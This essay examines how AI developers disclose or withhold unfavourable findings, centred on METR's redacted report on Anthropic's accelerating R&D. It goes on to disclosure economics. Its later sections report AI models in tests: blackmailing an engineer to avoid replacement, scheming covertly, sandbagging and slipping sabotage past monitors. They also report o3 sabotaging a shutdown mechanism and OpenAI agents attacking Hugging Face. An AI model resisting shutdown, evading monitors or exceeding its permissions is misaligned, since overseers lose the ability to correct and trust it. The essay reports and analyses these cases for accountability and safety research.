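According to the extracts in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used in training, and data on how Anthropic's training methods had become more efficient. It also held about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers collected and analysed data for METR and commented on its work. METR called the access unprecedented, but its evidence had gaps even before Anthropic made redactions, because the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and Anthropic refused to hand over relevant information in a few cases.

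METR's central finding relies on an index that combines many test results into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reported that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the old rate, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may have improved less at other work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent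 of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, but considered that number very uncertain.

Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in a technical document on its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because its access let it include newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR revealed that Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October. Zvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace.

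METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). People who read only the public version couldn't have discovered this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded to METR's findings at length but didn't address this criticism.

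### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended significantly on that material. The findings did depend significantly on it, according to a German translation of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

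The published evidence includes informal Slack polls, in which staff using the newest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Readers can't see most of the evidence that METR found more informative.

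The redactions probably most undermine METR's conclusion about what might slow Anthropic down. METR saw no sign that a shortage of data or computing power, for instance, would become a serious obstacle within 12 months. But its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Zvi writes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. So readers don't know what changed METR's mind or whether further information might have changed it again.

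McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions. He said revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive, and that it could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic was still assessing the pros and cons.

The second reason is better than most arguments for corporate secrecy. If a new training method had doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, publishing the method could speed up every competitor. Numbers that don't reveal a method are usually safer to publish, but if they showed that most of the improvement came from better data, for example, competitors would know to focus on data.

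Anthropic also had money at stake, since it planned to sell shares to the public later that month. It isn't obvious how this would have affected what it let METR publish. The finding that progress had doubled might have pleased investors, but it was awkward for a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in September. Anthropic let METR publish the finding, so there is little sign that the company removed material according to how bad it made the company look.

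### Whether the redactions changed the conclusions

METR said that it was free to publish its broad conclusions about risk, and McCandlish said that METR had "complete independence" in forming them. Neither side has suggested that Anthropic changed those conclusions. But ETV Bharat reports that the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of the speed-up.

Zvi thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the public report does. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. METR's team also disagreed internally. Another expert who read all 100 pages might put the true figure at 1.4, or 2.6. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

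The exact figure could matter a lot because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of powerful models, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her colleagues' report and the policy, Anthropic already seemed to have crossed it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. If Anthropic disagrees with Cotra, outsiders will have trouble working out who is right.

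### Approval, redaction and silent exit

Anthropic's redactions were much heavier than those METR had described in earlier reports. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what it had removed: details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. Such a list is more useful than a bare assurance because a reader can judge that a few missing extracts are unlikely to have changed the result.

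OpenAI had more formal power over METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, because its communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR described an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and said the review did not change its conclusions or tone. METR did publish an embarrassing finding, that it had caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way.

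But METR also noted that OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. An informal understanding works well only until a company receives a conclusion it strongly dislikes. It is also hard to explain why communications staff had a role if the only purpose was to protect trade secrets, which lawyers and engineers are better at recognising.

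METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The companies could redact private information about themselves but could not veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made only minor edits in response.

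Each company could, however, leave the project silently. METR first wrote a private report for each one, and a company could withdraw at any point before it approved the release of its private information. If a fifth company had joined, learned from its private report that its safeguards were the worst of all, and left, METR would have published a report on the other four. The industry would then have looked safer than METR knew it to be. There is no evidence that a fifth company left, but these terms would probably have kept its departure from becoming public.

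METR also held back on its own initiative. It set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out a claim you can't defend is good practice, but METR said its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected such decisions. A flattering claim with equally weak support might therefore have stayed in.

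METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR's statement in this report that companies removed nothing else important therefore depends on its own judgement of what is important.

### The dispute over the word "independent"

In its August report on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, METR similarly wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

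OpenAI influenced the report in other ways. It defined which dates were part of the incident, as Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a post about the findings. It also supplied the transcripts. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They then edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, according to a Reuters investigation carried in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

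A company's comments on tone can be fair, for instance when a sentence implies more than the evidence supports. But readers can't compare the drafts, just as they couldn't with Google's paper on recommendation systems. The investigators also admitted that they didn't want to discourage developers from calling in evaluators after serious incidents, and that this concern affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

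Some readers objected to calling the investigation independent, because OpenAI had set its scope, could redact the text and could decline to invite METR next time. But OpenAI didn't write the conclusions, and it twice let the investigators come back for more data. The investigators seem to have used their own judgement, but OpenAI largely controlled the questions and evidence, so "external" would have been a more accurate word for the title.

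### The negotiations of October

In September Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said that they should have "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. The companies reportedly feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators as they worked.

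Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. When METR published a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring on 22 October, OpenAI's stated practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

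Even if both companies keep these promises, an evaluator may be unable to publish its best evidence. Another person told Reuters that the information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be what shows how risky a model is.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic then announced. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions publicly. Six METR employees have the highest level, which gives them publishing rights similar to the middle level's, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

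Under this arrangement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can demand redactions only in narrow categories. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* gives customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture as examples. The exception for privileged information could be broad, since senators have accused Meta of using legal privilege to conceal research. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors in large banks, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

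The November report didn't come under these rules. McCandlish said the work for it had begun much earlier and was separate. If METR's next report on Anthropic contains more of the underlying evidence, the new terms have probably made a difference.

METR published its own proposals the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews are especially valuable now that OpenAI has fired a researcher who says the company objected to how he communicated with METR. But openness about redactions doesn't limit them. METR was open about the redactions in November, and most of its best evidence was still missing.

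More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House that month includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

### What a partial report is worth

The argument for accepting these terms is that without them there would usually be no report. Without METR, the public wouldn't have known how Anthropic's unreleased models affected the trend, or that Anthropic's August report understated it. METR's conclusion is also more credible because it seems to have surprised METR's own team. Zvi writes that the team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt, who now works at METR, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

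The objection to these arrangements is that the developer gets credit for inviting scrutiny while keeping control of the evidence. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody tells them so. A reader commenting on METR's May report argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Even a completely honest evaluator can learn to avoid certain disputes with the developer.

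Both arguments have force, but the risk of false credibility is greater when an evaluator's conclusion is reassuring. A developer clearly benefits from a report that finds its model safe but leaves out the proof. It gains less from a report like the one on Anthropic, in which METR warned that progress was accelerating and might accelerate further. METR's frankness about its limits also helps, but only those who read more than the headline will see it.

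Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he wants legislators to see the full report. A regulator or a second evaluator could also read it in confidence and check whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions, without exposing that evidence to competitors. Anthropic's reasons for keeping those pages from the public would be much weaker reasons for refusing a confidential review.

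## Withheld findings compared with the bad news developers published

Anthropic let METR publish an awkward conclusion but removed most of the best evidence for it. Developers have also published unfavourable findings with their methods and numbers, including some about products they sell. Comparing these with the findings they allegedly withheld may show what kinds of bad news developers are willing to release.

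| Developer and period | Subject of the finding | What reportedly happened to it | Best evidence | Company's explanation | Can the public read it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2020–21 | Risks of large language models | Google told its staff to withdraw the paper or remove their names | Emails from both sides | Authors submitted it late and ignored relevant research | Yes, in a revised version |
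| Google, 2022 | Older methods beating its chip-design software | Google refused permission to publish | The leaked paper and a sworn complaint | Experiments didn't support the claims | Yes, through a leak |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Gemini doing worse than GPT-4; weaknesses in ChatGPT | DeepMind blocked both papers | Anonymous sources | General defence of its rules; "responsible disclosure" of security flaws | No |
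| OpenAI, 2024–25 | AI's harm to the economy | OpenAI became reluctant to publish | Anonymous sources | It has expanded its economic research | Nobody has identified a particular study |
| Meta, 2019–25 | Harm to children in virtual reality; better mood after a week without Facebook | Lawyers blocked, edited and deleted research; Meta stopped the Facebook study and published nothing | Sworn statements and internal documents | Privacy law; a flawed experiment | Only quoted extracts |
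| OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2024–26 | No particular finding | Contracts and dismissals discouraged staff from speaking | Contract wording and named former employees | Staff mishandled information (OpenAI); it won't enforce the ban on people who leave (Google) | Nothing to read |
| Anthropic, 2026 | What is speeding up its AI research | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's report | Both METR and Anthropic say so | Trade secrets, and the risk of helping others go faster | The conclusions, but not most of the key evidence |

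The public can read Google's two disputed papers, though Google didn't choose to release either one.

The best internal documents concern Meta, whose studies weren't about AI models. The allegations about chatbots, at DeepMind and OpenAI, rest on anonymous sources, which are weaker evidence than documents. Any theory about what AI developers hide from their customers therefore depends heavily on research about a different kind of product or on anonymous claims.

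### Models that misbehaved in tests

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it released a 120-page safety report that described the model attempting blackmail. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) explains that testers had placed the model inside a fictional company and let it read the company's email, where it learned that a newer model was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers had designed the scenario so that the model could either accept replacement or threaten the engineer, and it frequently chose to threaten the engineer.

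A month later Anthropic published similar tests of 16 models from several developers. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96 percent of the time. The rate was 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to let a fictional executive die. Anthropic called that setup "extremely contrived". It also said it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas real situations usually offer other options. The percentages therefore don't measure how often Claude would blackmail anyone at a real company.

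In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, reported that OpenAI's models sometimes schemed, or secretly pursued goals they weren't supposed to have. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, special training reduced covert actions from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in the o3 model and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in o4-mini, but rare, serious failures remained.

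The researchers also gave readers a reason to doubt this improvement. The models often recognised that they were being tested, and The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that this recognition reduced scheming. Some of the models may have behaved better only because they recognised the test.

OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-6 Astra is harder to dismiss as the product of an artificial experiment, because it concerned how well OpenAI could supervise a model it was releasing that day. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. It could also sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

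OpenAI added that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the flags came from a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, a model that reveals less in its reasoning could get fewer flags without behaving any better.

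OpenAI listed the problem fifth among seven points and wrote that Astra's monitorability "has decreased". The longer model card describes "a substantial decrease", as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports. Both documents are public, so OpenAI didn't hide the decrease, but it used the milder wording in the document more people were likely to read.

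### Harm to people who use chatbots

Two studies of ordinary users are better evidence that developers will publish bad news about what they sell.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab examined whether people become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. They used software to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion and collected 4,076 survey responses. Most people rarely used ChatGPT in an emotional way, but among about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode, a small number showed signs of emotion in more than half of their conversations.

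The same team ran a 28-day experiment, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which 981 of 2,539 recruits completed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a professional-sounding voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less, depended on it more emotionally and used it more compulsively.

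The study doesn't prove that ChatGPT made anyone lonely. The researchers randomly assigned the version of ChatGPT and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a breakup in the second week, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more talkative. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues couldn't rule out that holidays or the season caused the average changes over the month.

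Still, a reviewer who wanted to protect the product could have cut many of the findings. People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes with text. The engaging voice with no set topic was also the most common combination among the heaviest tenth of users, whose social lives and dependence got worse. Other results were better for OpenAI, as voice users did better than text users once the analysis allowed for time spent. OpenAI asked people about loneliness and dependence and published the answers, whereas Sattizahn alleges that a lawyer at Meta made him remove this kind of question.

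In the other study, Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that would write all the code if asked. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, this group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The group with AI finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

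This result was awkward for Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant, and the company made it more visible by describing it on its own website. Anthropic acknowledged there that the result might seem to conflict with its earlier finding that AI can cut the time some tasks take by 80 percent. It suggested that AI may speed up work people already know how to do while making it harder to learn new skills.

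But the study was less damaging to Anthropic than it looks. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o rather than Claude. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), other experiments had already found repeatedly that AI can improve people's work without improving their ability to work alone afterwards, and that it sometimes reduces that ability. Anthropic could also point to a remedy, since Claude Code has a learning mode meant to encourage understanding. In the study, people who asked the assistant for explanations scored 65 percent or more, while those who relied on it heavily averaged less than 40 percent. That comparison is weak, though, because each group had only two to seven people, who chose for themselves how to use the assistant.

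### Voluntary and forced disclosure

A disclosure is stronger evidence of a developer's openness if the developer could have kept the finding private. This seems true of the blackmail tests, the scheming study and both studies of users, because there is no sign that a victim, journalist or court forced the developers to publish.

Anthropic also invited criticism of its February 2026 risk report by giving METR private material for a review. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) replied, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

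It is harder to say whether OpenAI's disclosure about Astra was voluntary. The Information had reported on the model's design two days earlier. On the day of that report, OpenAI wrote that it would release its new model with "additional chain-of-thought monitoring", which Gizmodo found vague. OpenAI is unlikely to have designed and run all its tests in two days, so it may always have planned to publish the results. But after the news story, withholding them would have looked like concealment. The Stack adds that being able to observe a model's behaviour is critical under some regulatory regimes, which may have given OpenAI another reason to publish them.

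OpenAI published an account of the attack on Hugging Face, but it couldn't have kept the attack secret because the victim was another company. It did more than the minimum by letting METR investigate, so even a forced disclosure can contain details that a company chose to give. Meta had much less choice about its internal studies, most of which came out through leaks, whistleblowers and lawsuits.

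Voluntary and forced disclosures also tend to leave out different things. OpenAI and MIT published their questions, their methods and the instructions they gave their software, but not what OpenAI's managers thought of the results or whether anyone asked for changes. For Project Mercury, the public has seen what some employees wrote about the results but not how many people took part. As a result, readers can rarely judge both the science of a study and the developer's motives.

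Developers publish some safety reports late and others not at all. Goldman notes that in April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it wasn't a "frontier" model. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and an expert called the report "meager". There is no evidence that either company was hiding an unfavourable finding.

Once a model is public, outside researchers can fill some of these gaps by testing it. Palisade Research, for example, found that o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. But outsiders can't reproduce a study that relies on private conversations.

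### Whether the subject makes a difference

Developers may tend to publish frightening results about what AI might do one day and withhold evidence that their products hurt people now.

Strauss and colleagues identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers from companies and universities, and found that the companies increasingly studied how to align and test models before release and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that addiction and the loss of skills are overlooked risks of AI.

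Yet OpenAI's study of emotional dependence and Anthropic's study of coding are about those two risks. The pattern doesn't hold strictly for withheld findings either, because the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report was about the dangers of advanced AI rather than harm to customers. The companies seem to prefer some subjects, but they also publish on others.

A subject can also be missing because nobody got round to studying it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) reviewed papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found none specifically on the safety of several AI systems interacting. The subject was very important by the time OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but in 2024 it wasn't an obvious source of embarrassment, so the companies probably neglected it rather than suppressed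 it.

A narrower pattern fits better, in which developers may publish bad news unless it shows that their own product harmed its users. OpenAI and MIT studied OpenAI's own product but couldn't show that heavy use caused harm. Shen and Tamkin could show cause and effect, but they tested another company's model. Some of Meta's staff thought Project Mercury had shown that Meta's own product harmed users. But Meta also took part in the experiments by Allcott and colleagues, which found that people felt slightly better after leaving Facebook. With so few studies, that one exception is enough to leave the pattern in doubt.

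### Lawsuits, sales and the company's message

The withheld findings generally carried more legal risk than the published ones. Nobody can sue over the blackmail of a fictional engineer, whereas Meta's records of harm to children could help plaintiffs. Google's paper on leaked training data suggests the same concern on a smaller scale, since its authors reportedly cut an explanation of the legal risks. The main exception is OpenAI's study of dependence, which the company published even though a user suing it could cite the findings.

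Fear of lawsuits can't explain everything in the table, though. DeepMind is unlikely to have expected a lawsuit over a paper in which Gemini did worse than GPT-4, and Anthropic gave commercial and safety reasons for its redactions. The pattern also depends heavily on examples from Meta, so it may apply less to chatbots than to social media companies that were already facing legal action.

Expected damage to sales is a weaker guide to which findings developers publish. Goldman reports that Anthropic faced a backlash over its safety report, with some people saying it would make users distrust Claude. A month later, Anthropic published a comparison in which Claude tied for the highest blackmail rate among the models Nolan names and did worse than OpenAI's GPT-4.1. DeepMind allegedly refused to publish a comparison in which Gemini did worse than an OpenAI model.

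The two comparisons wouldn't have hurt sales equally. A customer choosing a chatbot probably cares more about which one gives better answers than which one blackmails people in a contrived test. Anthropic also presented blackmail as a risk common to the whole industry, which spread the damage among its competitors.

Bad news about Astra also hurt OpenAI's reputation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's choice of design alarmed several safety experts, mainly because they feared other companies would copy it and take it further. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning readable.

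Critics might say that developers publish bad news when it suits their message. The blackmail tests support Anthropic's argument that AI is dangerous and needs careful handling. One of its product leaders told Goldman that the company wanted to pressure "all the labs" to become safer. The scheming study let OpenAI announce a problem and a treatment that seemed to work, which is consistent with Kwon's later statement that the company should "build solutions".

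This explanation is hard to falsify. If Anthropic had hidden the blackmail tests, the same critics could have said that it was afraid of scaring customers. The explanation also predicts poorly. METR's finding of faster progress supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence for that finding. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning was less readable even though it had no ready remedy.

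### Outside partners

Whether bad news gets published may depend less on the subject of the research than on whether outsiders took part. MIT researchers worked on the study of dependence, Apollo on the scheming study, and academics on the Facebook experiments that Allcott and colleagues published. Google couldn't stop the language-model survey because two of its authors worked for a university. By contrast, employees wrote the chip-design paper and did the virtual reality research, and they needed their employer's permission to publish.

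OpenAI and MIT also registered their research questions publicly before the trial began. If the results had never appeared, outsiders could have noticed and asked why, which they can't do for a study they have never heard of.

An outside partner helps less when the company controls publication. Nielsen worked on Project Mercury, but the results still weren't published, and METR couldn't prevent Anthropic's redactions. A cautious company may also invite academics only into studies it is already willing to publish, so their involvement may not be the reason those studies are published.

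It is difficult to separate any of these explanations from differences between the companies. Most of the identifiable findings that developers allegedly withheld came from Google and Meta, while the five main published examples came from Anthropic and OpenAI. An apparent preference for certain subjects could therefore just reflect which company did the research. OpenAI would be the best test because it has published alarming results about its models and allegedly avoided publishing others about jobs. But nobody has named a jobs study that it withheld, so there is nothing to compare with the findings it released.

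## How far to discount what developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic have published unfavourable findings that they could have kept private. Outsiders don't know how many other unfavourable findings developers have kept private, so they can't tell from these examples whether to trust the rest of what developers publish. But readers can work out how much difference the missing studies could make, and medical researchers have measured that difference for one class of drugs.

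### The argument from published bad news

The argument against industry capture goes roughly like this:

1. If companies had captured their researchers, the researchers would hide bad news.
2. Developers publish bad news.
3. So companies have not captured their researchers.

The second premise is true. The conclusion follows if the first premise means that captured researchers would hide all bad news, but that is implausible, because a company has little reason to hide a finding that doesn't threaten it. Captured researchers would more plausibly hide some bad news, but then the conclusion doesn't follow, because a company can publish bad news on one subject and hide it on another.

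Suppose a company finishes 20 studies that find its model misbehaves in artificial tests and 20 that find its product harms customers. It publishes 12 of the misbehaviour studies and two of the harm studies. The company has withheld 18 of its 20 findings about harm, yet readers who see 14 unfavourable studies may well think it is unusually frank.

Published bad news is still some evidence that a company is open, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a less open company would have been to publish the same thing. Suppose an open company would publish an alarming test result with probability 0.8, since even open companies run out of time or find mistakes in their methods, and a selective company would publish it with probability 0.6. Publication then favours openness by only 4 to 3. A reader who began by thinking the company equally likely to be open or selective should now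 put the chance that it is open at 57 percent.

Three such results would raise that to 70 percent if the company decided on each one independently. It probably wouldn't, because managers who approved one paper about blackmail in a fictional office would have much the same reasons to approve the next.

Publishing a finding is much better evidence of openness when a selective company would almost certainly have hidden it. If an open company would publish a study of harm to its customers with probability 0.8 and a selective one with probability 0.1, publication favours openness by 8 to 1. So OpenAI's study of emotional dependence on ChatGPT should count for more than another test in which a model schemes. It might have counted for even more if it could have shown that ChatGPT caused the harm.

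One hidden finding also isn't enough reason to distrust everything a company says. In the first example, the open company leaves an alarming test result unpublished with probability 0.2, and the selective company does so with probability 0.4. Learning of one such unpublished result therefore favours selectivity by only 2 to 1.

### Correcting for selective publication

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal coined the term "file drawer problem" for researchers' tendency to publish positive results more readily than negative ones (Sparks, 2009, *Prying Open the File Drawer*). He imagined a worst case in which nothing researchers test has any effect, about 5 percent of their studies seem to find one by chance, and journals contain only those studies.

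If readers know how often each kind of result gets published, they can correct for the missing studies. Call the publication rate of favourable results *f* and the publication rate of unfavourable results *u*. Then:

**true odds of an unfavourable result = published odds × *f*/*u***

The odds are the ratio of unfavourable to favourable results, so if 20 percent of results are unfavourable, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The formula works because publication multiplies the number of favourable studies by *f* and the number of unfavourable ones by *u*, and multiplying the published odds by *f*/*u* reverses this.

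Suppose a developer publishes 80 percent of its favourable results and 30 percent of its unfavourable ones, and 20 percent of its published studies are unfavourable. The odds that a published study is unfavourable are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.8/0.3 gives the odds for all its studies, about 0.67, so 40 percent of them are unfavourable. For example, if the developer finished 100 studies, 60 favourable and 40 unfavourable, it would publish 48 of the favourable ones and 12 of the unfavourable ones, so 12 of its 60 published studies, or 20 percent, would be unfavourable.

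Only the ratio of the two publication rates matters. A developer that published 8 percent of its favourable results and 3 percent of its unfavourable ones would mislead readers about the proportion of favourable results as much as the developer in the example, though it would publish a tenth as many papers. So a developer can't rebut a complaint about suppression by pointing to the large number of papers it has published.

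Nobody outside the AI developers knows *f* or *u*, the rates at which favourable and unfavourable results are published, because outsiders can't see how many studies each company finished. The rates probably differ between companies, and between subjects within one company. If 20 percent of published results are unfavourable, the share among all results, published or not, is also 20 percent when the two rates are equal. It is 33 percent if favourable results are twice as likely to be published, 50 percent if they are four times as likely, and 71 percent if they are ten times as likely.

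Readers can instead ask how biased a developer would have to be for their conclusion to change. If one in five of its published studies finds harm, then most of its studies, published or not, could have found harm only if the developer was more than 4 times as likely to publish a study that found no harm as one that did. If only one in twenty finds harm, it would have to be more than 19 times as likely. A conclusion that would survive any plausible bias is fairly safe, even if the exact bias is unknown.

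Scaling up the number of unfavourable results to correct for withheld ones is useless if a developer publishes none on a subject, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. The reader then has to decide what their absence means.

### How to read silence

Economists have studied a similar problem since at least 1981. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't lie about them, perhaps because the buyer can check or the law forbids false advertising. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer should assume the worst. The salesman then does best by revealing everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year.

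Suppose five developers have each measured how often their chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Customers know that the rates are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent, but not which developer has which. If all five keep quiet, customers assume that each has the average rate, 3 percent. The developers at 1 and 2 percent would look better if they published, so they do. The average for the remaining three is now 4 percent, so the developer at 3 percent publishes too. That leaves two with an average of 4.5 percent, so the developer at 4 percent also publishes. Customers can then work out that the silent developer's rate is 5 percent.

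If AI research worked like this, there would be little need for whistleblowers. Economists soon found two reasons why it might not.

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia considered what happens when disclosure is costly, for instance because it helps competitors. Suppose publishing costs each developer as much as appearing 1.2 percentage points worse. The developers at 1 and 2 percent still publish. The developer at 3 percent doesn't, because publishing would improve its apparent rate by only one point, from 4 percent to 3. Three companies now stay silent, including one whose chatbot is average. Customers should still think less of a silent company, but they can't assume its chatbot is the worst.

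The other reason is that outsiders may not know whether there is anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. One answer is that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast, so a manager with a bad one can pass for a manager with none.

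In AI research too, a company that has hidden a study looks just like a company that never did one. Suppose there are 100 questions about a developer's products, and the true answer to 40 of them is bad. The developer studies 90 of the questions, chosen without regard to the answer, then publishes the 54 good results and hides the 36 bad ones. It also publishes nothing on the 10 questions it never studied, four of which have bad answers. The answer is therefore bad for 40 of the 46 questions on which the developer is silent, or 87 percent, compared with 40 percent of all the questions.

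Now suppose the developer also leaves half of its good results unpublished, for commercial reasons or because nobody had time to write them up. It is then silent on 27 more questions, all with good answers. Of the 73 questions it is now silent on, 40 have bad answers, or 55 percent, so silence is much weaker evidence of a bad answer.

| Chance that the developer did the study | Good results it keeps secret | Chance that the answer is bad, given silence | Chance that it is hiding a bad result, given silence |
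|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 87% | 78% |
| 90% | Half | 55% | 49% |
| 10% | None | 43% | 4% |

The last column is lower because a product can be harmful even if the developer never studied it. The difference matters when someone accuses a company of suppression. In the bottom row, the product is slightly more likely to be harmful than the reader first thought, but the chance that the company is hiding anything is only 4 percent.

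OpenAI has not published a measurement of how many jobs ChatGPT has eliminated. If its economists have never managed to produce one, the silence means little. But they have said they are trying to track layoffs, so the silence becomes a little more suspicious each year. It would be more suspicious still if OpenAI announced that it had finished such a study and then published nothing.

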